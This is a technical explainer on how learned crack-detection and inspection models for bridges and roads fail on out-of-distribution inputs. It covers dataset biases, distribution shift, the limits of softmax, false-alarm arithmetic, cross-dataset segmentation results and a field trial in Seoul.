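# Out-of-distribution failure of learned components in critical infrastructure monitoring

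## How a trained monitoring model can fail on unfamiliar inputs

Structural health monitoring means measuring a bridge, tunnel or building in use to find damage before it becomes dangerous. For most of its history, it has relied on visual inspection and sensors fixed to the structure. Operators now also photograph the concrete with drones and run the pictures through a machine-learning model. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (Plevris, 2024) describes such models as supplementing, and sometimes replacing, manual inspection. Researchers have built similar models for railway wheels, power lines and welds.

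A model of this sort is a learned component: training examples, rather than a rule written by an engineer, determine how it separates damaged from sound material. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs in those examples. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the training data in a way that may invalidate what the model learned. The model still returns an answer for such an input, in the same format and often with the same apparent confidence as for any other.

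### From photographs to a verdict

Many research models that sort images of concrete into "crack" and "no crack" learn from one public dataset, *SDNET2018*. To make it, Dorafshan, Thomas and Maguire (2018) took 230 photographs of bridge decks, walls and pavements and cut them into 56,092 square tiles. Each tile covers about 60 by 60 millimetres of concrete, and 8,484 of them (15%) show a crack. For variety, they included cracks from 0.06 to 25 millimetres wide and tiles with shadows, stains, holes and debris. But they took every picture with one camera, from half a metre away, in a narrow range of lighting. The bridge decks were sections kept in a laboratory at Utah State University, and the walls and pavements were on the university's campus. *Assessment of Cracking Development in Concrete Precast Crane Beams* warns that such controlled conditions may bias a model towards certain cracks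 and surfaces. The dataset remains in use. *Automatic bridge crack detections* used its 2,025 cracked deck tiles, all from that laboratory, for a model meant for drone inspection of bridges.

Someone then has to label each tile, and people disagree about cracks. In *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection* (2021), experts re-examined the SDNET2018 test images that a model had misjudged, roughly 4% of the test set. They found that about half of those images were mislabeled under the Japanese standard for cracks in concrete. Part of a model's measured error may therefore come from wrong labels, and a model that agrees perfectly with the labels has learned their mistakes too.

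Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step so that its answers on the examples match the labels more closely. In *TinyML pipeline for efficient crack classification in UAV-based structural health inspections*, Zhang, Nürnberg and colleagues (2026) took a small network already trained on everyday photographs and retrained it on SDNET2018 tiles. They picked 8,400 tiles with cracks and 8,400 without, because a model trained on unbalanced data can do well by favouring the more common answer. This is sensible practice, but it makes the training data less like what the model would see in the field. Half the chosen tiles show cracks, compared with 15% in the full dataset and presumably far fewer on a sound bridge.

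The model outputs a score, and a developer has to choose the threshold above which the system reports a crack. The detection rate (also called recall, or true positive rate) is the share of real flaws that the system finds. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Developers choose the threshold using data like the training data, so they know what the two rates will be only for that kind of data.

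Developers then test the model on images held back from training, and the result depends on how they choose those images. Zhang and colleagues kept all the tiles from one photograph on the same side of the split, so that a model could not score well by recognising the other half of a crack it had trained on. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for power-line inspection by drone, shows that even this can be too lenient. When it split the data by image, all 41 towers in the test set also appeared in the training set. It compared a conventional image network with a larger model that handles both pictures and text. The larger model's average detection rate was 4.4 percentage points lower on the split by image, but 8.0 points higher when no tower appeared in both sets. A buyer relying on the split by image would have picked the wrong model for new towers. Both splits used the same six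 classes, so neither measured how the models handle a kind of defect that training left out.

Suppose the crack model passes its test and is then used on a bridge where a slow chemical reaction inside the concrete has caused map cracking, a mesh of hairline cracks. None of the training tiles showed such a mesh, but many showed rough surface finishes labeled "no crack". If the mesh resembles rough texture in the features the model uses, the model will label it "no crack" too.

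### What training promises

The general statement behind this example needs one definition. The risk of a model is its expected error under a distribution. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the correct answer, and L for a loss function that gives the cost of a wrong answer (in the simplest case 1 for an error and 0 otherwise). Then the risk under a distribution P is

R_P(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

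Nobody can directly compute R_P(f), the model's expected loss over the distribution P, because nobody has all of P. Training instead lowers the empirical risk, the average loss over the n available examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard justification that if the examples are a fair and large enough sample from P, the empirical risk approaches R_P(f), so lowering the empirical risk also lowers R_P(f).

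In use, the inputs come from some other distribution Q, and the risk there is

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [ R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ].

Training acts on the first term. Nothing in the procedure refers to Q, so nothing in it limits the term in brackets. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rule "cat or dog" fits those photographs perfectly, and so does the rule "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if that pixel is yellow". The two rules disagree on every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow, and the training data contain no evidence for choosing between them. In practice nobody expects a network to learn the second rule, but that expectation must rest on a further assumption about which rules a network tends to learn,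 and the classical guarantees do not supply one.

A model can also fail completely on a rare kind of input with little change in its overall risk. Suppose it errs on 2% of familiar inputs and on every example of a new kind of crack, which makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs in the field. Its risk in use is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 1, or about 2.1%, so total failure on the new crack raises the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also discusses this tail risk, noting that average performance can improve smoothly while a model still fails catastrophically on rare, safety-critical cases.

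### Ways in which the field can differ from the training data

Distribution shift means any difference between P and Q. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same (P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x)), as when a camera lens fogs or a model trained on daytime pictures runs at night. *Damage detection in railway wheels from impact-induced ultrasonic ring-down* (2026) appears to show an example in a model that classifies wheels by how the vibration from an impact dies away. The study used two datasets of eleven wheelsets each, one from MxV and one from Norfolk Southern. When trained on data from both, the model correctly classified 73% of healthy positions on the wheels and 79% of defective ones. When trained only on the MxV wheels and tested on the Norfolk Southern wheels, it labelled nearly every position defective, so it correctly classified 90%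 of defective positions but only 6% of healthy ones.

Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, so that P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). The Japanese experts' review of SDNET2018 suggests how this could happen with cracks. If two authorities use different crack widths as the threshold for damage, the same hairline crack can count as damage for one and as sound concrete for the other. A model trained on the first authority's labels would then misclassify pictures of that crack by the second authority's standard.

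A novel class is a kind of object or fault that was absent from the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes it as a label that had probability zero in training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025), early work on factory inspection concentrated on cases where the training data covered every conceivable defect, although real plants have few defect samples and keep producing new types. Tamang and colleagues treat new classes as a form of concept shift, while other writers use the terms semantic shift or label shift. Whether an input belongs to a novel class also depends on how the labels were defined. For a model that names crack types, the map cracking is a novel class, and none of the available labels is correct. A two-way model does have the correct label, "crack", but no training example connected that label to such a picture.

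Researchers can measure how badly a model does on an unfamiliar fault type by leaving that type out of its training data. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) did this with software that looks for faults in data from a particle detector at CERN. With the relevant type missing from training, the software found 3% of dead regions in the calorimeter, which measures particles' energy, and none of the faults in the sectors that record muons. Adding generic artificial faults to the training data raised those figures to 24% and 35%, which still left most of the faults unfound. According to the study, its "unseen" faults were new patterns from familiar mechanisms. Faults from a new mechanism could well be harder to find.

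### Why the model cannot answer "none of these"

A typical classifier ends in a function called softmax. For each known class k the network computes a raw score z_k, and softmax turns the scores into

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all known classes. The results are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities. Consider two tiles. The first gives raw scores of 5 for "no crack" and 1 for "crack". The second matches neither class well and gives 1 and −3. Both come out as 98% "no crack", because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Whatever the low scores might have revealed about a poor match disappears in the division.

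In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) traced this failure to the network's structure. Because its outputs must sum to one over the known classes, the network has to choose one of those classes for every input. In their example, it labelled a picture of rocks "baseball". Adding an "other" class helps only with the odd objects that somebody thought to collect, since no training set can hold every unknown thing. Bendale and Boult found that rejecting answers with a low top probability helped only a little, because the network is uncertain about only a small fraction of unknown inputs.

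Operators can catch a false alarm more easily than a missed defect. *CERBERUS* (2025), a benchmark for crack detection, reports a model that had no graffiti in its training data and marked graffiti as a crack with high certainty. The system draws a box around the graffiti, and somebody looks at it and sees paint. An inspection would likewise expose the error of the railway model that called healthy wheels defective. A missed novel crack produces no box. A two-way model applies the label "no crack" both to sound concrete and to anything it does not recognise as a crack, and people rarely review the tiles with that label, so the miss is likely to go unnoticed.

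Confidence scores do little to reveal missed defects, even of familiar kinds. In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on 1,004 images of machine parts, 110 of them defective. It was 97.4% accurate and missed 19 defects. When they sent every "no defect" answer with a confidence below 0.95 back for checking, they recovered 2 of the 19. Their own method, which compares two maps of the image regions behind an answer, recovered 10 and wrongly flagged 64 sound parts. A more aggressive version recovered 17 but flagged 468 of the 887 sound parts that the classifier had passed. The training data included these kinds of defect, so the result is not direct evidence about novel ones, but it shows that a wrong "no defect" answer can come with high confidence.

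Research on unfamiliar inputs has two aims. OOD generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs outside the training distribution, as when the model calls the mesh a crack. OOD detection means recognising that an input is unfamiliar, so that nobody relies on the model's answer. The usual detector computes a score for each input and rejects those that score below a threshold, and much of the research concerns which score to use. Tamang and colleagues argue that a dependable system needs both abilities. It should still identify an ordinary crack in a blurred photograph, but when it meets an unknown form of damage, the useful response may be to call an engineer.

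### The operational design domain and its gaps

Safety engineers write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely, which are called its operational design domain. For the crack model, these might be dry concrete bridge decks, photographed in daylight from half a metre. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), describes three nested regions. The largest is the world, which includes everything a system could conceivably encounter. Inside it is the operational design domain, and inside that is the region the model has learned. The learned region does not fill the domain, because the training data for the rest were too sparse or wrong. It also has holes, which come from the choice of model or the way training went.

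The paper's example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign with only a few training pictures is in the "grey zone". A sign that the training data covered but the finished model fails to recognise is in a "hole".

For the bridge, written limits are a partial defence. A conscientious operator will not use the concrete model on a steel girder, which is outside the domain. The 19 missed defects in the experiment by Dong and colleagues look like holes, and the map cracking is in the grey zone. The deck is concrete, the day is dry and bright, and the camera is at the right distance, so the operator has met every stated condition, but the model is still working outside what it learned. The specification cannot simply exclude map cracking, because the developers would have to know which crack types to list, and they lacked that knowledge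 when they collected the data.

Hodge and colleagues caution that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, and a system may handle it perfectly well. However, the operator can no longer be assured that it will, because the argument for safety rested on the stated conditions. A detector of unfamiliar inputs will therefore raise some alarms that correctly identify an unfamiliar input but are of no practical use.

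### Two sums

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when flaws are rare. If 10 of 1,000 images show a flaw, a model that always answers "no flaw" has an accuracy of 99% and a false alarm rate of zero, even though its detection rate is also zero.

Real benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Dorafshan and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 95.5% on the pavement tiles of SDNET2018, but 21,726 of the 24,334 tiles show no crack, so a program that always answered "no crack" would score 89.3% on that mix. The network's advantage of about six points is useful, but much less impressive than 95.5% sounds. The best model on *StructDamage* (2026), a newer collection of some 78,000 images of damaged surfaces, reached 98.6%. That overall score also doesn't show how well the model detects each kind of damage, and no score on its images can measure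 performance on kinds of damage that the collection lacks.

The other sum concerns the proposed cure. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and that an OOD detector catches 95% of the novel inputs while raising a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Of its 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or 1.9%. In general, with p for the share of inputs that are novel,

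share of alarms that are real = p × detection rate / [ p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate ].

Plevris works through nearly the same case for damaged buildings. If 1 in 1,000 buildings is damaged, and a test detects 98% of the damaged ones but also flags 5% of the undamaged ones, then 1.92% of its alarms are real. Perfect detection would raise this only to 1.96%, so the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. For half of the OOD detector's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

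This matters in practice because there are so many inputs. At the tile size of SDNET2018, 100,000 tiles cover 360 square metres, roughly the deck of one short road bridge. If one deck produced five thousand false alarms, somebody would spend days looking at ordinary concrete or, more likely, stop checking the alarms. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) calls this danger alarm fatigue, where people come to ignore true alarms as well as false ones.

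### Why infrastructure is exposed

Any learned system can encounter unfamiliar inputs, but several features of infrastructure make such inputs likely and the resulting errors slow to surface. The most obvious is that serious faults are rare. Hodge and colleagues note that some classes are missing from training data because examples are too expensive or dangerous to collect, or occur too seldom. The faults with the worst consequences therefore tend to have the fewest examples.

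Structures also differ from one another, and each changes with age. Two bridges of the same design may differ in their concrete, traffic, repairs and exposure to salt. Operators keep infrastructure for decades, and a deck that resembled the training data in its tenth year may not in its fortieth. The conditions around infrastructure change too. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity demand from past use and weather, which fail as the climate changes and renewable generation spreads.

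Operators also often learn late whether a model was right. A forecast of tomorrow's sales can be checked tomorrow, but a crack below the surface may take years to become visible. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that correct answers are often absent or delayed once a model is in use, so operators commonly watch for changes in the input data instead. Such changes do not show how the model's performance has been affected. When a model wrongly reports "no crack", operators also lose the reason to send someone to the spot, and so the chance to discover the error.

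Finally, a model used at many sites can repeat the same error at all of them. If two inspectors each miss one crack in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of a model that misses one in ten still miss one in ten when run on the same picture, because they return identical answers. If an operator uses a model on 500 bridges and its training data lacked map cracking, it is liable to miss map cracking on all 500, and comparing results across bridges will not expose the error.

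## Crack detection in roads and bridges: models tested on other datasets

A developer can estimate how well a crack detection model will perform on unfamiliar concrete or asphalt by training it on one public dataset and testing it on another. Researchers have run many such tests, and scores usually fall, in the worst cases to about a third of what a model trained on the second dataset achieves. These tests are useful for predicting performance on new surfaces and with new cameras, but much less useful for types of crack that were absent from the training images, such as the map cracking in the earlier example.

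### Scoring a crack pixel by pixel

Most of the tests use segmentation, in which a model marks each pixel of a photograph as crack or background. From the resulting map, called a mask, engineers can measure a crack's length, width and branching, which they need to judge how serious it is. Labeling a whole tile of the photograph as cracked or uncracked only shows them where to look.

To score a mask, researchers compare it with one that a person has drawn. Let TP be the number of pixels that both masks mark as crack, FP the number that only the model marks, and FN the number that only the person marks. The two usual scores are intersection over union (IoU) and F1, which some papers call Dice:

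IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU and F1 both range from 0 to 100%. Neither counts the pixels that the model correctly labels as background, so a large area of uncracked concrete cannot inflate them as it inflates accuracy. For a single mask, F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 50% corresponds to an F1 of 67%.

When a crack is thin, small errors in width or position greatly lower both IoU and F1. If the annotator drew a line one pixel wide and the model follows it perfectly but draws it three pixels wide, each pixel of length gives one true positive and two false positives, for an IoU of 33% and an F1 of 50%. If the model instead draws a one-pixel line one pixel to the side, both scores are zero. On a crack twenty pixels wide, an extra pixel on each edge lowers F1 only to 95%.

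### Five datasets and their labels

*CrackSegFlow* (Asadi, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) trained one network architecture separately on each of five public datasets and tested each resulting model on the other four. The table combines the paper's description of the datasets with details from a Georgia Tech review, *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Surface | Camera | Images | Share of pixels labelled crack |
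|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackTree260 | Pavement | Ordinary camera, visible light | 260 | 0.46% |
| CRACK500 | Pavement on a university campus | Mobile phones | 500 | 2.84% |
| CrackLS315 | Asphalt | Line-scan camera, laser light | 315 | 0.25% |
| CFD | City roads in Beijing | Smartphone, fixed settings | 118 | 1.62% |
| S2DS (crack images only) | Concrete structures | Various, at inspection sites | 167 | 0.36% |

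The share of crack pixels varies more than elevenfold across the five datasets. Some of this variation comes from real differences in the cracks and in camera distance, and some comes from how people drew the labels. CrackTree260 and CrackLS315 label each crack with a centre line one pixel wide, whatever the crack's width, while the other three datasets do not. Because of this difference, which is a form of concept shift, a model trained on one of those three can be scored as wrong on CrackTree260 for outlining a crack the way its training data did.

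Disagreement about what counts as a crack adds to the problem, and keeping labels consistent takes a lot of work. Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026, *Cracks in the Foundation*) wrote separate labelling instructions for each kind of camera and structure in a large European dataset of bridge damage. They revised the instructions over five years as engineers settled doubtful cases, and sent back any batch in which a sample had more than 10% errors. Most crack datasets are made by a small group with its own labelling habits, so a model's results on another dataset reflect differences in labelling as well as differences between the roads.

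### What happened when the models moved

For four of the datasets, Asadi and colleagues cut 500 patches centred on cracks and kept 10% for testing. For CFD, they used the original 118 images and kept 20% for testing. The table gives each model's F1 score on each test set, in percent. The three figures in bold are for models tested on the dataset they were trained on.

| Trained on | CrackTree260 | CRACK500 | CrackLS315 | CFD | S2DS |
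|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackTree260 | **55.1** | 48.4 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| CRACK500 | 37.0 | **72.7** | 33.9 | 64.0 | 53.7 |
| CrackLS315 | 47.4 | 46.1 | **52.3** | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| CFD | 18.5 | 55.5 | 18.5 | – | 39.6 |
| S2DS | 28.1 | 53.6 | 23.6 | 51.7 | – |

Averaged over the five datasets, models had an F1 of 63.3 when tested on the dataset they were trained on and 42.1 when tested on a different one. IoU fell from 47.5 to 28.2, or about 19 points. Better network design is unlikely to make up this difference, because when the same researchers compared seven architectures on a single mixed dataset, the best and the worst differed by 7.4 points of IoU.

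The test sets are small (about 50 patches each, except CFD, which has 24 images), so differences of a few points between two cells may be noise. Because the patches are centred on cracks, the scores are also a poor measure of false alarms on long stretches of undamaged road.

For a given pair of datasets, scores depended strongly on which was used for training and which for testing. The model trained on CFD scored 18.5 on CrackTree260, but the model trained on CrackTree260 scored 51.3 on CFD. The best transfer was from CRACK500 to CFD, at 64.0, and the reverse scored 55.5. These gaps are hard to explain by how different the two datasets are, because the difference between the photographs is the same in both directions.

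Crack thickness explains much of the difference in scores between datasets. Every model trained on another dataset scored worse on CrackLS315 than on CRACK500 or CFD. The same was true of CrackTree260, except for the model trained on CrackLS315. Both datasets label cracks as one-pixel lines, and each was the best training source for the other (47.4 and 42.8), although one used an ordinary camera and the other a laser-lit scanner. This suggests that the camera was not the main obstacle. Models also transferred well between CRACK500 and CFD, which both contain phone pictures with wider labels.

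The direction of transfer matters because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a model trained on centre lines draws a three-pixel line along the middle of a crack ten pixels wide, it gets three pixels right and misses seven, for an F1 of 46%. That is close to what the line-trained models scored on CRACK500, but an inspector would still see the crack on the screen. A model trained on wide cracks may miss a hairline crack entirely. Asadi and colleagues show examples of the CFD model on CrackTree260 in which the traces are broken and long stretches of crack are missing, so drawing lines too thickly was not the only reason for its score of 18.5. F1 does not measure the share of cracks detected, so two models with the same F1 can differ greatly in how reliably they find cracks.

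### Thresholds carried over from the source

A second cause, the fixed score threshold, is hard to separate from the effect of thickness. A segmentation model labels a pixel as crack if its score exceeds a threshold. Asadi and colleagues chose the threshold on validation images from the source dataset and kept it for every target. This is realistic, since an operator at a new site has no labelled images for choosing another. But suppose crack pixels typically score 0.8 on the source, the threshold is 0.5, and faint cracks on the target score 0.4. The model then misses these faint cracks, even though it correctly scores them above their background.

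If the threshold is at fault, a handful of labelled images from the new site would be enough to reset it. But if the network's scores do not separate hairline cracks from asphalt, no threshold will help. Rerunning the same trained models with a threshold chosen on the target dataset would show how much of the loss disappears. The study does not include this test, so it is unknown how much of the fall to 18.5 a new threshold would recover. It is also unclear which images were used to set the CFD model's threshold, because the study describes only a training set and a test set for CFD. That model's IoU and F1 scores on CrackTree260 are also identical to its scores on CrackLS315, perhaps by coincidence.

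### Synthetic cracks matched to the target

*CrackSegFlow* mainly proposes a remedy, which is to train on artificial images whose cracks resemble those at the new site. One generator produces masks with a requested share of crack pixels, and a second turns each mask into a realistic image of cracked pavement.

Both rely on a technique called flow matching. In training, the program takes an image of pure noise x₀ and a real image x₁ and blends them:

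x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

Along this path, the blend moves from noise to photograph at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. A network learns to predict that velocity from the blend, t and the crack mask. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until t reaches 1. The photograph generator receives the mask again at every stage of its decoder and amplifies the features along the crack's edges, because a line one or two pixels wide otherwise tends to fade out.

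To adapt a model from one dataset to another, Asadi and colleagues measured the share of each mask covered by cracks in 10% of the target's training masks. They then generated masks with the same distribution of shares, four times as many as the target has training images, and sometimes thickened or thinned the crack lines. A generator trained only on the source dataset turned these masks into synthetic photographs. They trained a new segmentation model only on the resulting pairs of masks and photographs.

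Average F1 on datasets other than the one used for training rose from 42.1 to 56.9. For a model trained on CFD and tested on CrackTree260, F1 rose from 18.5 to 51.3, nearly the level of a model trained on CrackTree260 itself. The improvement was smaller when the training images showed concrete. For a model trained on S2DS and tested on CrackLS315, F1 rose from 23.6 to 35.1.

The synthetic images kept the look of the source dataset's pavement and changed only the cracks. Since they recovered so much of the lost performance, a large part of the original gap seems to have come from the shape and labelling of cracks, and less of it from texture or lighting. However, synthetic images also helped when the model was tested on the dataset it was trained on. Adding sixteen synthetic pairs for each real one raised the CrackTree260 model's score on its own test set from 55.1 to 65.9. Some of the 14.8-point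 gain may therefore come from having more, and more varied, training data. A comparison with synthetic cracks that ignored the target's statistics would settle this, but the published comparison is with real images only.

For an operator, the weak point is the 10%, which with 400 training patches means 40 pictures from the new site on which somebody has already traced every crack. That is a modest amount of work for a road authority moving a model from one city to another, but someone must know what the cracks there look like before the model goes into use. If nobody has recognised map cracking on a bridge deck, there are no masks of it to measure. The statistics would not capture it anyway, because they mostly measure how much of the picture is crack, and a mesh of hairlines can have the same crack share as one wide crack.

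One part of the method needs less advance knowledge. The researchers took about 1,000 drone pictures of uncracked pavement in Illinois, generated more in the same style, and painted artificial cracks onto them. A model trained on these pictures learns to treat shadows, joints and road markings as background. An operator could collect uncracked pictures at any new site in an afternoon. Using them this way should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar surfaces, though it adds no new kinds of crack.

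### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

Many researchers now expect crack detectors to fail less on new datasets if they start with a network already trained on millions of general images and adjust it, instead of training one on a few hundred pictures of cracks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), for instance, was trained to outline objects using 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks. They argue that a training set this large includes most textures and lighting conditions, so a new road surface will differ less from the training data.

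Zhang and colleagues trained CrackSAM, a version of the pretrained Segment Anything Model (SAM) tuned on cracks, and a conventional network, ResUNet, on a merged collection of public crack datasets. They then tested both on two datasets outside that collection. On DeepCrack, a set of ordinary photographs, CrackSAM reached an F1 of 64.4 against ResUNet's 56.8. On 3DCrack, a set of laser scans in which brightness represents height, the scores were 39.2 and 37.5. Pretraining therefore raised F1 by nearly eight points on new photographs but by less than two on a new type of sensor. On the laser scans, CrackSAM found 76% of the crack pixels, but only 32% of the pixels it marked were crack, so most of its errors were false positives.

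Adding training images from both target datasets raised CrackSAM's score to 81.6 on DeepCrack and 71.1 on 3DCrack, and ResUNet's to 74.2 and 76.7. Labelled target images made more difference than the choice of model, and with them ResUNet, the conventional network, beat CrackSAM on the laser scans in 3DCrack. Without target images, the pretrained CrackSAM was beaten on DeepCrack by CycleGAN, an older method that learns to translate photographs into crack maps without matched pairs. CycleGAN scored 74.5 there but did very badly on the laser scans.

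The strongest-sounding claim concerns DinoV2, a model that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. A press release, *Teaching AI to spot concrete cracks without heavy labeling* (EINPresswire, 2026), claims strong accuracy and generalisation across datasets. The underlying paper is *Autonomous detection of concrete cracks using self-supervised DinoV2* (Zhu, Braytee and colleagues, 2025), and the full results are in the lead author's thesis, *Domain Adaptation Strategies for Cross-Domain Concrete Crack Classification* (Zhu, 2025). Zhu attached a small classifier to DinoV2 to sort whole images into "crack" and "no crack", trained it on one of four datasets and tested it on the other three.

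When trained on CCiC, which contains 40,000 image tiles from buildings on one campus, the system transferred well to two other datasets. It found 99% of the cracked images in a collection by Xu and colleagues and 89% of those in HBC2019, which contains photographs of a historic building. It found only 47% of those in SDNET2018, the dataset of bridge decks, walls and pavements described earlier. Its accuracy there was still 86.3%, but labelling every image "no crack" would give about 85%. Even a system trained on SDNET2018 found only 70% of its cracked images, so unfamiliarity is not the only reason the dataset is hard, and doubtful labels are probably another. Systems trained on the Xu or HBC2019 images found between 56% and 58% of the cracked images in SDNET2018, but roughly three in four of their alarms were false.

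Zhu also reports that DinoV2 usually beat five conventional networks, but this comparison is hard to use. The conventional networks were trained from random weights, which few developers would choose today. Their recall scores also appear to average the crack and no-crack classes, while DinoV2's scores cover only cracks. A conventional network that labelled every image "no crack" therefore received a recall of 50%.

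The most favourable evidence comes from *Inspect Any Crack* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, October 2026). They adjusted fewer than 30,000 of the 38.9 million parameters in the smallest version of SAM2, SAM's successor, using OmniCrack30k, a merger of more than twenty crack datasets. On three datasets excluded from training, the model achieved F1 scores of 67.8 for roads, 67.5 for façades and 74.5 for concrete. The average, 69.9, is higher than its score of 62.5 on OmniCrack30k's own test images.

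Models do not normally score higher on unfamiliar datasets than on those they were trained on, so the held-out datasets must be easier. The size of any remaining gap therefore cannot be determined from these figures. One would need the score of a model trained on the road pictures to know whether 67.8 is close to the best achievable score, and Asadi and colleagues' table is useful because it includes such a figure for several targets. The new results do support the claim that a model trained on twenty datasets at once works tolerably on a twenty-first. Model size made less difference on the held-out datasets, where the largest SAM2 version beat the smallest by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.5 on the datasets used for training.

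Models still need crack-specific training. Without it, the small SAM2 reached an F1 of at most 12.9 on the road pictures. Farronato and colleagues found the same on their 12,896 images of European bridges and other structures. They scored models by mean average precision, which counts a predicted outline as correct only if it overlaps the labelled one enough, and averages the results over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. SAM3, given text prompts, scored 2.0%. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 235 billion parameters, scored 2.4% on the easier task of drawing boxes. Models trained on the dataset reached about 24% for outlines, and the best of them was built on a pretrained network.

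Those numbers somewhat exaggerate the failure, because the measure heavily penalizes errors on thin shapes. Given the correct box around each defect, SAM3 scored 56% on algae and 1.9% on single cracks. The tests also left out the largest commercial models. Still, it is fair to conclude that a general model that handles everyday objects well cannot be used on bridges as is.

Rostami and colleagues also ran a small experiment that isolates one change in conditions better than comparing datasets does. They photographed the same crack, 1.5 millimetres wide, with the same phone from eleven distances. Up to 30 centimetres, the system measured the crack's width to within about 1%. At 40 centimetres it measured 2.0 millimetres, and at 120 centimetres it measured 6.1 and the mask broke into four pieces. They recommend that each pixel cover no more than 0.08 millimetres, and a longer lens can achieve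 this from further away. An operator can write such a limit into the operational design domain and check it automatically for every picture.

### New surfaces and new kinds of crack

All of these studies test whether a model still recognises familiar kinds of crack when the surface, camera or labelling rules change. They don't separately measure whether it recognises new kinds of crack. Some of the target datasets may well contain crack patterns that the source lacked, but researchers can't pick them out because most crack datasets have a single label, "crack". A model that found every straight crack in CrackTree260 and missed every mesh could have the same F1 as one whose errors were spread evenly.

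Two existing datasets could be used for a proper test. Farronato and colleagues label single cracks, net-cracks (their term for map or alligator cracking) and cracks with mineral deposits as separate classes, with 1,992 net-cracks in the full-size images. They trained on all the classes because their purpose required it. BCL, a bridge dataset listed by Zhang and colleagues, separates 2,036 patches of cracked steel from 5,769 patches of cracks in other materials. BCL is less suitable because training on one group and testing on the other would change both the surface and the kind of crack.

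Using the European data, a researcher would train one model with net-cracks and another without, on the same number of images from the same kinds of bridge, and compare how many net-cracks each finds. The second model's training set would have to exclude every image that shows a net-crack. If only the labels were deleted, the net-crack pixels would count as background, and the model would learn to treat them as sound concrete. Any crack images used in earlier tuning would also have to exclude net-cracks, which is difficult to guarantee for a model pretrained on pictures from the internet.

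The annotators drew single cracks as thin lines but filled in each net-crack as one solid area. A model that had never seen a net-crack might trace every hairline in it, which would alert any inspector, and still overlap poorly with the solid area. The test should therefore count a net-crack as found if the model marks a reasonable part of it as any type of damage. The two models also need to have the same false alarm rate on sound concrete, or the one that marks more of everything will appear to generalise better. The dataset excludes pictures without defects, so those would have to come from elsewhere.

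None of the studies above tested a model on crack types left out of its training, although researchers on ultrasonic inspection have done this with other flaws. Until someone does the same for cracks, the good results on new surfaces are weak evidence of how models will handle new crack types. A mesh of cracks consists of thin dark lines, so a model that has learned to detect such lines may respond to it. But the rough finishes labelled as sound in the earlier example are an equally strong reason to doubt that it will.

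### A field trial in Seoul

Operators have evidence from field trials as well as benchmarks. In November 2026 the Seoul Facilities Corporation, which maintains bridges and overpasses in the city, announced a device for finding concrete that is likely to break loose and fall. According to The Korea Times' *Seoul turns to AI to spot falling concrete risks on bridges, overpasses*, an inspector on the ground uses it to strike the underside of the deck, and an algorithm estimates from the sound how likely the concrete is to have deteriorated. Until now, workers have gone up in lift vehicles, hit the concrete with hammers and listened. In trials at two bridges, the device's results matched those of conventional detailed inspections at 106 of 107 points.

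Tests on real bridge decks, with whatever traffic noise and awkward angles were present, provide evidence that a benchmark cannot. The device's results nearly matched those of the existing method, without lane closures or work at height. It also responds to hollow or loose concrete that a photograph might not show.

The 99% agreement is harder to interpret because the published figures do not separate damaged points from sound ones. If all 107 points were damaged, the detection rate was 99% and the trial did not test for false alarms. If 100 were sound and 7 damaged, and the one disagreement was a miss, the detection rate was 86%, and a device that always reported "sound" would have agreed at 93% of the points. One disagreement in 107 is also statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, even if the points were independent, which is doubtful with only two bridges.

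The trial probably did not include any unfamiliar damage. If a kind of deterioration missing from the device's training sounds occurs at one point in a thousand, a sample of 107 points has about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, the trial would record a failure only if the conventional hammer inspection had found the damage. If the inspection and the device both missed it, their results agreed and the point counted as a success.

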